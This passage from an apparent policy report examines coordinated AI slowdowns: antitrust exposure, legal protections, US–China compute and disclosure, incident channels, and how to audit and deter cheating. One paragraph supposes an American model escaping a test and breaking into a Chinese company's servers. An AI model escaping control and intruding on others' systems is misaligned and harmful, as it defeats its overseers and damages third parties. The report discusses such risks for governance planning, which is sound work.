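The public statements alone look like weak proof of an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to allege facts that suggest an actual agreement, since rivals often behave alike without one. Musk's "Dario is right" expressed an opinion, and Altman's specific commitment was to bring in evaluators. The working group could matter more, depending on what its members discussed. Rivals may meet to discuss safety tests or to lobby for a new law, but they may not use the meetings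 to agree on how fast each will develop its next model.

The plaintiffs also have to show a loss, although no price rose. They argue that subscribers pay partly for continuing improvements, so slower progress at the same price amounts to an overcharge. If 10 million subscribers paid $20 a month for a year and a jury decided that a slowdown had made the service worth 10% less, the loss would be $240 million and the tripled award $720 million. The plaintiffs could collect the full award from any one of the companies.

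The plaintiffs concede in their complaint that the alleged agreement was too recent to have affected products on sale. METR's later finding that Anthropic had probably doubled its pace of improvement would not help them either. However, a company can violate Section 1 by making an agreement it never carries out.

As of Levine's last update, on 3 October, the companies had not responded and no court had ruled on the claims. Their responses were due in mid-October, and the court set a first case conference for 23 December. News outlets had reported no ruling by early December. Even if the companies win, the suit shows how quickly private plaintiffs can turn a public call for coordination into a claim for damages.

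### Whether the companies need a waiver

In his September essay, Amodei wanted the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). He said the government would not have to take part in these conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome consistent federal safety requirements but did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before beginning.

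The two positions are compatible because they concern different steps. OpenAI can admit evaluators without consulting anyone. Under Amodei's plan, companies would also coordinate their pace, and they would need legal protection to do that. A waiver that covered only conversations would not be enough, because the companies would also need permission to agree on a limit.

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, told a Senate hearing around the same time that "there is no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate under an antitrust exemption. He feared they would collude and stifle competition. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

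The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, was also sceptical, doubting the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety rules and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. By October the companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration's worry about "moat-digging" is reasonable, because a limit on new frontier models could protect the companies that already have the best ones.

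Some competition lawyers think current law already gives the companies enough room to coordinate on safety. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing routes offer different degrees of protection and oversight. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts about the issue in November. Most opposed an antitrust exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One pointed out that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards.

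Informal government approval would not exempt an agreement to slow down from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and accepted their scheme to prop up petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity. Companies that signed the White House Accord could therefore face antitrust liability if they agreed on a slowdown at its regular meetings, even if the president approved.

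### Seven possible forms of protection

The existing and proposed remedies differ mainly in whether they cover an agreement to slow and whether they stop private lawsuits:

| Remedy | Could it cover a slowdown? | Would it stop private lawsuits? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency guidelines | Only as a statement of how the agencies would judge one | No | Old guidelines withdrawn, new ones apparently not issued |
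| Business review letter | Yes, for one specific proposal | No | Available |
| Research joint-venture statute | Mostly no | No, but it can limit damages | In force |
| Defense Production Act agreement | Possibly, with a government sponsor | It provides a defence | In force |
| Cybersecurity information-sharing exemption | No | Yes, for cyber threat information | Enacted in 2015 |
| Bill introduced in July 2026 | Yes, for listed risks | It would provide a defence | Before Congress |
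| Legal duty to slow | Yes | Yes, for what the law requires | No such federal law |

**Agency guidelines.** The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. On 23 February 2026, the agencies opened an inquiry into replacing them (DLA Piper, *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines*, 2026). Several groups, including the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), wanted the new version to cover AI safety. The agencies were still working on the replacement in July and appear not to have issued anything by early December. Ferguson opposed withdrawing the old guidelines, so he may favour a replacement despite his doubts about the AI companies.

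Restoring the old text unchanged would do little to help a slowdown. Its main safe harbour covered collaborations with at most 20% of a market, and its safe harbour for research required at least three other independent research efforts. The International Center for Law & Economics proposed restoring the 20% limit and adding a 25% limit for research. An agreement among all the leading developers would fail either test, and would fail more clearly as more developers joined.

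Companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department and request a business review letter stating whether it would sue. A favourable letter states only the department's present intention, so a later administration could change course, and state attorneys general and customers could still sue. The reviews often take months, according to Just Security, but in 2020 the antitrust agencies promised answers within a week for pandemic-related projects. A letter would suit an auditing arrangement better than an urgent pause, because companies could describe the auditor's rules in advance.

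The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research carried out under a contract by the rule of reason. Companies that notify the government face only actual damages, not triple damages. Felstead thinks joint safety tests and shared benchmarks would probably qualify. But the law excludes most promises to limit a member's other research, as well as agreements that restrict the supply of products. Felstead suggests amending it to allow temporary, reviewable pauses tied to specific dangers.

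The same law also protects bodies that set technical standards, which might help the one Hassabis proposed. But the protection doesn't extend to the body's members, who could still be liable for what they agreed there.

**Defense Production Act agreements.** Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among companies to support national defence. Officials supervise the meetings and keep records. The attorney general must also find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose. Companies that follow the agreement then have a defence against antitrust claims, including private lawsuits. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this procedure to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment. A slowdown agreement would instead reduce supply, and its sponsor would have to explain how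 that helped national defence. An administration that sees the companies' request as an attempt to keep out competitors seems unlikely to sponsor one.

**The cybersecurity exemption.** In 2014 the agencies said that competition law should not prevent companies from sharing information about cyber threats. Companies still hesitated, and in 2015 Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which exempts this sharing. AI developers could use the exemption to report an attack or a software vulnerability, but not to compare training runs. The act is a useful precedent because it covers a specific type of information shared for a specific purpose, without exempting an entire industry.

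Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and two House members introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act on 23 July. It follows the 2015 law but would also protect coordinated delays in developing or releasing AI. A protected delay would have to address one of six kinds of risk, including help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, and AI self-improvement that creates one of the other risks.

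To use the protection, a company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to address such a risk. It would also have to control how its staff used what they learned and notify the Justice Department before any coordinated delay. The department could still ask a court to stop conduct likely to increase the danger. Just Security's writers, who helped develop the proposal, think these conditions make abuse highly unlikely.

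Under the "exclusively" condition, a company that slowed partly to save money, or to let a product team catch up, might lose its protection, and its rivals could not easily know its motives. A slowdown meant to give society more time in general might not fall under any of the six risks. The bill suits a pause after a dangerous discovery better than a permanent limit on pace.

**A legal duty.** Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds, because obeying it would not be a conspiracy. A law requiring them to report their figures to a regulator would similarly remove most of the antitrust risk from disclosure. Companies could still be liable if they privately agreed to go further than the law required. Encouraging an agreement, as New York lawmakers did in September, does not provide the same protection. Under Supreme Court precedent, a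 state can shield companies only if it clearly adopts the policy and actively supervises them.

Guidelines and a review letter would be enough for many forms of disclosure, but companies that want to enforce a joint limit on the pace of AI development need either action by Congress or a government willing to sponsor the agreement.

### Designing disclosure with less legal risk

Companies can reduce their exposure by sending the most sensitive figures only to an auditor:

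| Information | Risk if rivals exchange it privately | Safer arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Safety incidents and vulnerabilities | Low | Share directly, without customer or price data |
| Total chips | Low to moderate | Publish, or have an auditor confirm the total |
| Dates and sizes of planned training runs | High | Report to an auditor, who announces only breaches |
| Loss and test scores of internal models | High | Have an auditor say whether a model passed an agreed limit |
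| Prices, customers and launch plans | Very high | Do not share |

These arrangements reduce the risk from exchanging information but do not make the limit itself legal. A company that wants to stay clearly within existing law should let the auditor report its figures but decide its own pace. It could change its pace after reading a rival's report, since reacting to a competitor is lawful without an agreement. But if companies designed the reports so that each would slow in response to the others, a court might infer an agreement. They would be safer if each published its figures for customers and governments as well as competitors.

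If companies agree on a pause, they should tie it to a specific danger and an objective test, and set an end date. They could also make it part of a joint safety project. Courts are more willing to accept a restriction that a legitimate joint project needs, and in Gan's model a commitment to shared safety research also made a pause last longer. The project would need its own staff and results, or it would look like a pretext.

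Membership should be open to smaller developers, on terms they can afford. If the agreement covered only very large training runs, smaller developers would remain free to compete, which partly answers the charge that it protects large companies from competition. Staff who set prices or plan launches should not see the auditor's reports, and a competition lawyer should attend the companies' meetings.

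A right to leave at any time would make an agreement look less restrictive, but it would also make a breakout easier. The companies should not weaken the agreement this way just to please a court, because a pause that nobody trusts has little safety benefit to weigh against its legal risk. They could instead send the full terms to the Justice Department before anyone slows down. While they waited for an answer, evaluators could collect each company's figures, and each company could decide its own pace, as Anthropic did with its six-week delay.

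## Disclosure between American and Chinese developers

Even if a slowdown complied with American and EU competition law, it would leave out DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot AI and the other Chinese developers unless they agreed to join. Amodei argued in September that without them, an American slowdown may last only as long as the American lead. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, concludes that a global pause is not achievable without Beijing. He also thinks China has shown interest in safeguards largely to reduce the American advantage.

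President Trump treats the lead as a reason not to slow down at all. A day after Amodei published his plan, Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*).

The contrary argument is that Chinese developers have too little compute to overtake American companies that slow down for a while.

### How much less compute China has

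Huawei, China's largest AI chip designer, has one of the country's biggest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated its capacity for Epoch AI in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. They used the cooling equipment in satellite images to work out how much power the buildings could use, and Huawei's sales to infer which chips were inside. They put the total in operation at the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times as much capacity.

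Even so, Horinger could train a frontier model. The 90-day run in the earlier example, which requires 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, would take the whole site about 111 days at 40% utilisation. Colossus 2 could do it in eight days. Horinger would take 36 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, more compute than most Claude models released in 2026 needed.

China's chip shortage therefore restricts training runs less than it restricts experiments, research by AI agents and service to customers. Chinese technology leaders tempered expectations in January, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026). At a conference in Beijing that month, Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to its next generation of models.

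The Horinger estimate covers only part of China's compute. Cottier and Bye found two other Chinese sites that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger, and they estimate that Horinger had used only 11% of Huawei's stock of 910C chips by August. Huawei had sold 907,000 of those chips by the end of March, equivalent to about 690,000 H100s, or more than eight times Horinger's compute. That total excludes Huawei's older chips and all Nvidia chips.

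Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, where a satellite survey of China would miss them. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, put this foreign capacity at about 1 million H100 equivalents in 2026 and forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is 12 times the capacity of Horinger and nearly that of Colossus 2.

Other comparisons give very different ratios. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) compared the computing power of the chips each company makes. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) counted AI supercomputers by location. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) measured the power capacity of data centres of all kinds, and noted that published estimates for China differed 15-fold.

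| Comparison | US to China | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 and Horinger, November 2026 | 14 to 1 | Every other site |
| Output of Nvidia and Huawei | About 25 to 1 | Nvidia chips that Chinese companies own or rent |
| AI supercomputers, early 2025 | 5 to 1 | Who uses each machine, and everything built since |
| All data-centre power, end of 2026 | 2.3 to 1 | Which buildings hold AI chips |

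The gap could last for years if export controls hold. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to work quickly. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its chip output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. But Washington could close much of the gap itself by allowing chip sales. According to CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. China is also building power stations quickly, which could help it catch up, according to *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (Yew and Wen, 2026).

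American companies therefore probably have room to slow for some months. Chinese developers learn from American models after their release, so slower releases would hold them back a little too. A slowdown lasting years is much riskier, because the risk depends on China's capacity, which outsiders can only roughly estimate. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its compute unless cloud companies have to identify their customers or follow a similar rule. Figures from Chinese developers would also help outsiders learn this.

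### What keeps each side from disclosing

American export rules cover technical information as well as chips. A company may need a licence to share the information required to develop, produce or use a controlled product, and showing it to a Chinese citizen inside the United States can count as an export to China. The rules are stricter for companies on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which includes Huawei and the AI developer Zhipu. Publicly available information is generally exempt. A developer could probably disclose a training run's total compute without a licence, but might need one to share the code and chip settings that an inspector would use to check that figure.

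The department can also act suddenly. Goldstein reports that in June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, citing unspecified national security concerns. But since 2020 it has let American companies share some technology with firms on the Entity List when they write technical standards together. It could make a similar exception for figures that companies disclose to support a slowdown.

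Under Chinese law, a company may not know in advance what it is allowed to disclose. The State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, is broadly worded and covers science and technology. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires approval before a company gives data stored in China to a foreign court or law-enforcement agency, and exports of "important data" need a security review. A 2023 amendment extended the Counter-Espionage Law to documents and data that bear on national security. An engineer who told an American evaluator how many chips a company had could be taking a serious personal risk. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information.

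Export controls also make honest declarations risky for Chinese companies. A full list of Nvidia chips could prove that a supplier had broken American law, and a list of chips rented abroad would show Washington which loophole to close. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". Washington can pursue both aims, but a Chinese developer would have good reason to suspect that its declaration would help to enforce the controls.

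American companies fear that disclosure would help Chinese rivals copy them. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for training their own models. According to Asia Times (2026), intellectual property was expected to be near the top of the agenda when the American and Chinese presidents met in September. The American company Cursor has also borrowed from Moonshot, but with permission, building a coding model on one whose weights Moonshot had published.

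Lists of data centres could also help an attacker. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed that states deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage rival projects, through cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. A government that took the idea seriously would be reluctant to tell its rival where its data centres are. The danger is not only theoretical, since drones damaged Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026.

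A company that is willing to disclose can report only its own work. DeepSeek could accurately report its training runs without knowing about a secret military project. China's National Intelligence Law also requires organisations to assist the intelligence services. Chinese officials have similar reasons to doubt American companies. Goldstein cites a report that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations, presumably against China and Iran. Amodei wrote in November that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". A Chinese official could reasonably see a request from Anthropic for training figures as an attempt to gather intelligence.

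### What Chinese developers already publish

In some ways Chinese developers are more open than American ones. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba have published the weights of many of their best models, so anyone can download the models, examine their design and test them without needing permission.

Some have also published the kind of training figures that American companies keep secret. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model, from December 2024, gives the model's size, the amount of training data, the type of chip and the total chip time, 2.788 million hours. The model used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, the main training took

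6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

That is about a hundredth of the run in the earlier example. The report explicitly excluded the cost of earlier research and experiments, which would show how fast DeepSeek was developing its next model.

The Chinese developer Zhipu signed the international Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024, and 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a domestic set that December. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, publishes tests of whether models could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, but most Chinese companies publish less than Anthropic or OpenAI about dangerous capabilities found before release. The Chinese government learns more than the public does, because since 2023 companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to assess its security and register it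 with the internet regulator. However, this process focuses on content and training data.

Like American companies, Chinese developers do not disclose how many chips they have, their training data, their failed experiments or their internal models. ByteDance has not published the weights of the leading models behind its popular chatbot, Doubao. Everlyn and colleagues note that the biggest tenant of Chinese data centres does not file the annual report that American listed companies must publish. According to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, a leaked transcript of remarks by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, attracted attention because it gave specific details about the company's computing infrastructure.

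Open weights also show only what a Chinese developer could do some weeks or months ago, not whether it has since slowed down.

### Three summits in 2026

When Trump visited China in May, the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold talks on AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun as saying that the two leading AI powers needed to work together on development and governance.

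The United States and China wanted different things from the talks. China sought technical discussions instead of political ones, according to Quartz (2026). Laurie Chen of Reuters reported in early September that the United States wanted to cooperate on monitoring cyberattacks directed by AI, while China was concerned about American regulation of frontier models. Each side also suspected the other's motives. Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for talks because it feared it was losing. Goldstein holds a similar view of Beijing.

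American and Chinese officials held their first AI dialogue just before President Xi's visit to Washington in September (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). On 24 September, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*). In China's more ambitious account of the talks, Xi said the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*).

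Both governments then announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the almost identical sentences in which they announced this. The White House used "super intelligence", Trump's new name for AI, and said both sides had agreed to use it. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the full Chinese text, which used "AI". China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American choice.

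On 26 September, within hours of the American announcement, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) quotes him: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He added that he and Xi had not spent much time on AI. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that he rejected such calls again on 2 October, and also reported the White House Accord for American companies.

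The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had discussed superintelligence without defining it, and that the US government had tightened limits on chip exports just before the meeting. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

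| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name, September | "Super intelligence", by agreement | "AI" |
| Next dialogue, September | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Guardrails, Shenzhen | Trump said some joint ones were needed, without details | Both countries should keep AI "always under human control" |
| Military AI, Shenzhen | Bessent said humans must always be involved | No written statement of this agreement |

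The Chinese wording on Shenzhen comes from Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Voice of America reported in November that neither government's written statements contained the military agreement Bessent described. Udinmwen (2026) adds in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. Bessent separated the agreement from the race to build better AI, saying it had "nothing to do with competition" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). Nothing either government announced in 2026 commits it to report training runs, chip totals or test results.

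### What an incident channel conveys

An incident channel lets one government quickly tell the other that something has gone wrong. Suppose an American model escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese company's servers. American officials could say that the attack was unintended and explain how the model was getting in and how to block it. That could keep China from retaliating in the mistaken belief that the attack was deliberate.

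The two governments have not published rules for the channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to report. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* proposes limiting the channel to technical facts about shared dangers, such as malfunctions, loss of control, stolen models and misuse by criminals or terrorists. Under this proposal, reporting would be voluntary, and officials would exchange routine messages so that the channel would work in an emergency.

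Officials could send a message of this kind without disclosing when the developer trained the model, how much compute it used or what it is training now. As with the Paris Call's alerts, a country could speed up AI development without having an incident to report. Silence could mean that nothing had gone wrong, that nobody had noticed a problem, or that officials had chosen not to call. A government that wanted to hide a more capable model would also have a reason not to use the channel.

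The record of the two countries' military hotlines suggests that disclosure between their AI developers could stop during a political dispute. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, are more encouraged by the two militaries' regular talks about encounters at sea, which they think show that narrow, scheduled meetings can last. China suspended those talks in August 2022 over an American politician's visit to Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. The talks did survive, but the gap was longer than most proposed slowdowns.

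### Four routes for exchanging figures

| Route | What it could provide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Government to government | Figures for a whole country, and exemptions from secrecy and export rules | An unrelated dispute can stop it |
| Company to company | Agreement on how to measure training runs | Companies cannot speak for state projects |
| Unofficial experts | Shared definitions and frank discussion | No access to secret figures |
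| Neutral body or jointly trusted equipment | Checks that neither side controls | Nobody has built it for this purpose |

Only governments can remove the legal barriers or answer for secret state projects, but progress could still be slow. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recommend that the two governments use their official dialogue to exchange technical practices without trying to negotiate an agreement, and that they leave export controls and access to American models off the agenda. They want each delegation to include both senior officials and technical experts, since a 2024 meeting in Geneva stalled partly because of who attended. Their approach might keep the talks going, but discussing good practice would not show either side how fast the other was moving. Xiao Qian, writing for CISS, a security research centre at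 Tsinghua University in Beijing, also wanted practical cooperation despite the distrust. She thought China had not publicly set out a clear agenda, which left the United States to shape much of the discussion.

Companies understand the figures best and could compare their definitions of a training run within weeks. But their lawyers would have to clear the exchange under American export rules, Chinese secrecy law and competition law. No company can promise anything about its government's projects, so direct exchanges would be most useful for settling technical details after the governments had agreed to disclosure in principle.

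Scientists from both countries already meet unofficially. The best-known series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, has held meetings in Oxford, Beijing, Venice and Shanghai since 2023 and publishes joint statements. Participants in Oxford called on governments to require registration of models above a certain capability and to monitor large data centres, and those in Beijing recommended red lines for AI development. Geoffrey Hinton and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao attended the Shanghai meeting in July 2025. IAPS's *International AI safety dialogues* advises organisers to keep who said what confidential, and to consider publishing a summary so that outsiders know which concerns experts in both countries share. These scientists could draft, but not fill in, a reporting form that neither government would have to defend as its own proposal.

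Singapore or Switzerland might host a neutral body to receive both countries' figures. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing split over international AI governance, which would make it harder to choose a host. Washington and Beijing would also have to agree on the body's staff, and both would worry about spies. The trusted clusters and network monitors described earlier would reduce the need to trust people, but the two governments would first have to inspect and approve the equipment together. This route is therefore the best one for a strict slowdown but a poor one for a first exchange.

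### The smallest useful exchange

As a first step, each government could state, at a session of the official dialogue, the total compute used in the largest training run that any of its developers had finished by an agreed date three months earlier. Both would do the same six months later. Neither would name the developer, the site or the type of chip.

American and Chinese developers would first have to agree on what to count, including whether to include reinforcement learning. That agreement would be useful in itself, as the shared count of missile launchers was in SALT II. The second exchange would show whether the largest runs were growing. If China reported 5 × 10^25 FLOP and then 10^26, American companies would know that its largest run had doubled and that it had not slowed in this respect. The number would not reflect better methods or secret experiments, so it could not support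 a slowdown without other figures.

The risk for the United States is that Chinese developers could guess which released model the figure referred to, test it and work out how efficiently its developer had trained it. Leaving out the model's name and rounding the figure to the nearest doubling would limit this risk, but rounding would also hide small changes in pace. The US government would also have to collect the figure from companies that usually keep it secret.

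Disclosure would be politically riskier for China. A low number would suggest that export controls were working and encourage Washington to keep them, while a high one would raise questions about where the chips came from. But DeepSeek has already published enough for anyone to calculate the number for V3, so Beijing could hardly argue that every such figure was a state secret.

At first neither side could check the total the other reported. Satellite estimates might expose a total too large for any known site, but they would not expose one that was too small, and a country racing in secret would be more likely to understate its total. Each developer should therefore seal its training records before the exchange and give its own government a fingerprint of them to pass on. If the two countries later agreed on inspections, they could start with those records. They could also begin to declare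 whether a larger training run was under way, which would give each side warning before the other finished its next model.

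## Acting on what the disclosures show

Early warning of a rival's next training run is useful only if the participants have already agreed how to respond. Anthropic's June essay left three questions open: what triggers a pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. An agreement needs separate rules on these points for danger and for cheating, because every developer should slow down or stop if a report shows that a model is dangerous, but if it suggests that one developer is cheating, the others will want to speed up.

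### Rules to settle before the first report

Each developer would start by declaring its chips, its current training runs and the test scores of its best internal model. If the limit is a percentage of the starting level, developers have a reason to exaggerate that level. The declaration should therefore cover a month that ended before negotiations began, and the auditor should compare it with bills from chip suppliers and cloud companies.

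Reports would then be due on a fixed date, such as the tenth of each month. In nuclear safeguards, missing an inspection goal is not in itself evidence that a country has diverted material, according to FDD (2017), an American policy institute. Likewise, a late report should not in itself count as evidence that a developer has broken the agreement. If the developer's computers send the auditor a fingerprint of their logs every day, the developer cannot use a delay to rewrite the logs unnoticed.

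The agreement also needs a tolerance, the amount by which a figure can exceed the limit before the auditor asks about it. The IAEA's safeguards glossary describes tolerances of two or three standard deviations, a measure of the typical size of an error. But a developer could exploit any tolerance by exceeding its limit slightly every month. The 100,000 chips in the earlier example perform about 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP in 30 days. If that were the monthly limit, a developer that exceeded it by 5% every month would gain 5 × 10^24 FLOP each time and 6 × 10^25 in a year, six times the suggested threshold for declaring a run. The IAEA calls the nuclear version "protracted diversion". To catch it, the auditor should test the running total as well as each month's figure.

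### How often an alarm would be wrong

Suppose that an auditor tests one figure from each of four developers every month, and that an honest figure has a 2% chance of setting off an alarm. That makes 48 tests a year, so the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.98^48 ≈ 62%.

Now suppose that 2% of reports hide a violation and the test catches 80% of them. Out of 1,000 reports, 20 hide a violation, and these set off 16 alarms on average. The 980 honest reports set off another 19.6. About 45% of alarms (16 of 35.6) are therefore correct.

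A wider tolerance makes alarms more reliable but misses more violations. The table assumes that errors follow a bell curve and that every violation is the same size.

| Tolerance, in standard deviations | False-alarm rate per report | Chance of a false alarm in a year | Violations caught | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.05 | 2% | 62% | 80% | 45% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 38% | 72% | 59% |
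| 3 | 0.13% | 6% | 46% | 87% |

The IAEA generally chooses a false-alarm rate of around 1%. For a slowdown, it would be better to keep the narrow tolerance and follow each alarm with a second, independent test. If that test has the same error rates and also sets off an alarm, the chance of a violation rises from 45% to 97%.

A second check of an auditor's finding should use different evidence from the first, such as power readings, server logs or staff interviews. Repeating the original test many times would average out random errors but not systematic ones. If the auditor's software overcounts one type of calculation in March, it will do so again in April. The auditor can also look for systematic errors by measuring a job of known size.

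### Why automatic retaliation fails

With four honest developers, the chance of at least one false alarm is 7.8% a month. If all developers permanently returned to full speed after any alarm, the agreement would last about 13 months on average, even if no one cheated. But if they ignored alarms, a developer who cheated would face no penalty.

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, analysed the same problem in a cartel whose firms agree to restrict output to keep prices high. Each firm can see the market price but not the other firms' output, and the price can fall either because a firm has cheated or because demand is weak. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. When the market price drops below it, they all compete normally for a fixed period and then restrict output again.

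In this model no firm ever cheats, and the firms know that weak demand caused the fall in price. They still have to go through with the price war, because otherwise each would have a reason to cheat. The value of the cartel to a firm is

*V* = *D*/(1 − *β*) + (*G* − *D*)/(1 − *β* + (*β* − *β*^*T*)*F*),

where *G* is its expected profit in a normal month, *D* its expected profit in a price war, *F* the chance that a normal month sets one off, and *T* − 1 the length of the war in months. A dollar next month is worth *β* dollars now.

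The payoffs of the earlier game can serve as a developer's monthly scores in a slowdown, with 10 for each month all four developers slow down, 4 for each month they race, and *β* set at 0.99. If a false alarm ends the slowdown permanently, the developer averages only 4.7 a month. The average is 8.9 if the developers race for three months and then slow down again, and 9.6 if they race for one month.

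The shorter response can still deter cheating. Suppose a developer that cheats for a month scores 12 instead of 10. It gains 2 but raises the chance of an alarm that month from 8% to 81%, which loses it about 4 on average even if the race lasts only a month. If cheating is worth 30, the race has to last eight months to deter it, and the average score of honest developers falls to 7.8.

Green and Porter assumed that the industry is stable, so a price war leaves no lasting damage. But eight months of racing could produce much more capable models, which would still exist when the slowdown resumed. Green and Porter also assumed that firms cannot single out a suspect for punishment, but AI developers would file separate reports, so they could investigate one company while the others kept to their limits.

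Later theory favours a narrow trigger with a severe punishment. The economist David Pearce, quoted in *Green Porter Model and APS1986* (2010), explained that combining a broader trigger with a milder punishment usually loses efficiency because it distinguishes good conduct from bad less well. An inquiry can help tell the two apart before anyone imposes a severe penalty. It therefore seems best to set a broad trigger for inquiries and a narrow one for punishment.

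### How long an inquiry can take

A cheat benefits from every week an inquiry lasts. The IAEA estimates that a country could turn plutonium metal into the parts of a bomb in 7 to 10 days, and low-enriched uranium in 3 to 12 months. In *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, Cochran (2005) pointed out that the agency's detection goal for the most dangerous material was one month, so inspectors could meet the goal and still not notice until a country had finished the parts. He also thought a month was too short for diplomacy to work.

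Jennekens and Lovett (1989), in *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards*, described wide disagreement over how to divide effort between faster detection and more sensitive detection. The parties to a slowdown can partly avoid this choice by using a quick, imperfect test to start an inquiry and a slower one to settle it.

A response to cheating could still take 130 days, or 4.3 months. If a developer starts cheating on the first of the month, 30 days pass before the month ends and another 10 before the report is due. An inquiry and decision might take 30 more, and a rival that had slowed down might need 60 to return to full speed. In Gan's model, a follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, so the response would come barely in time.

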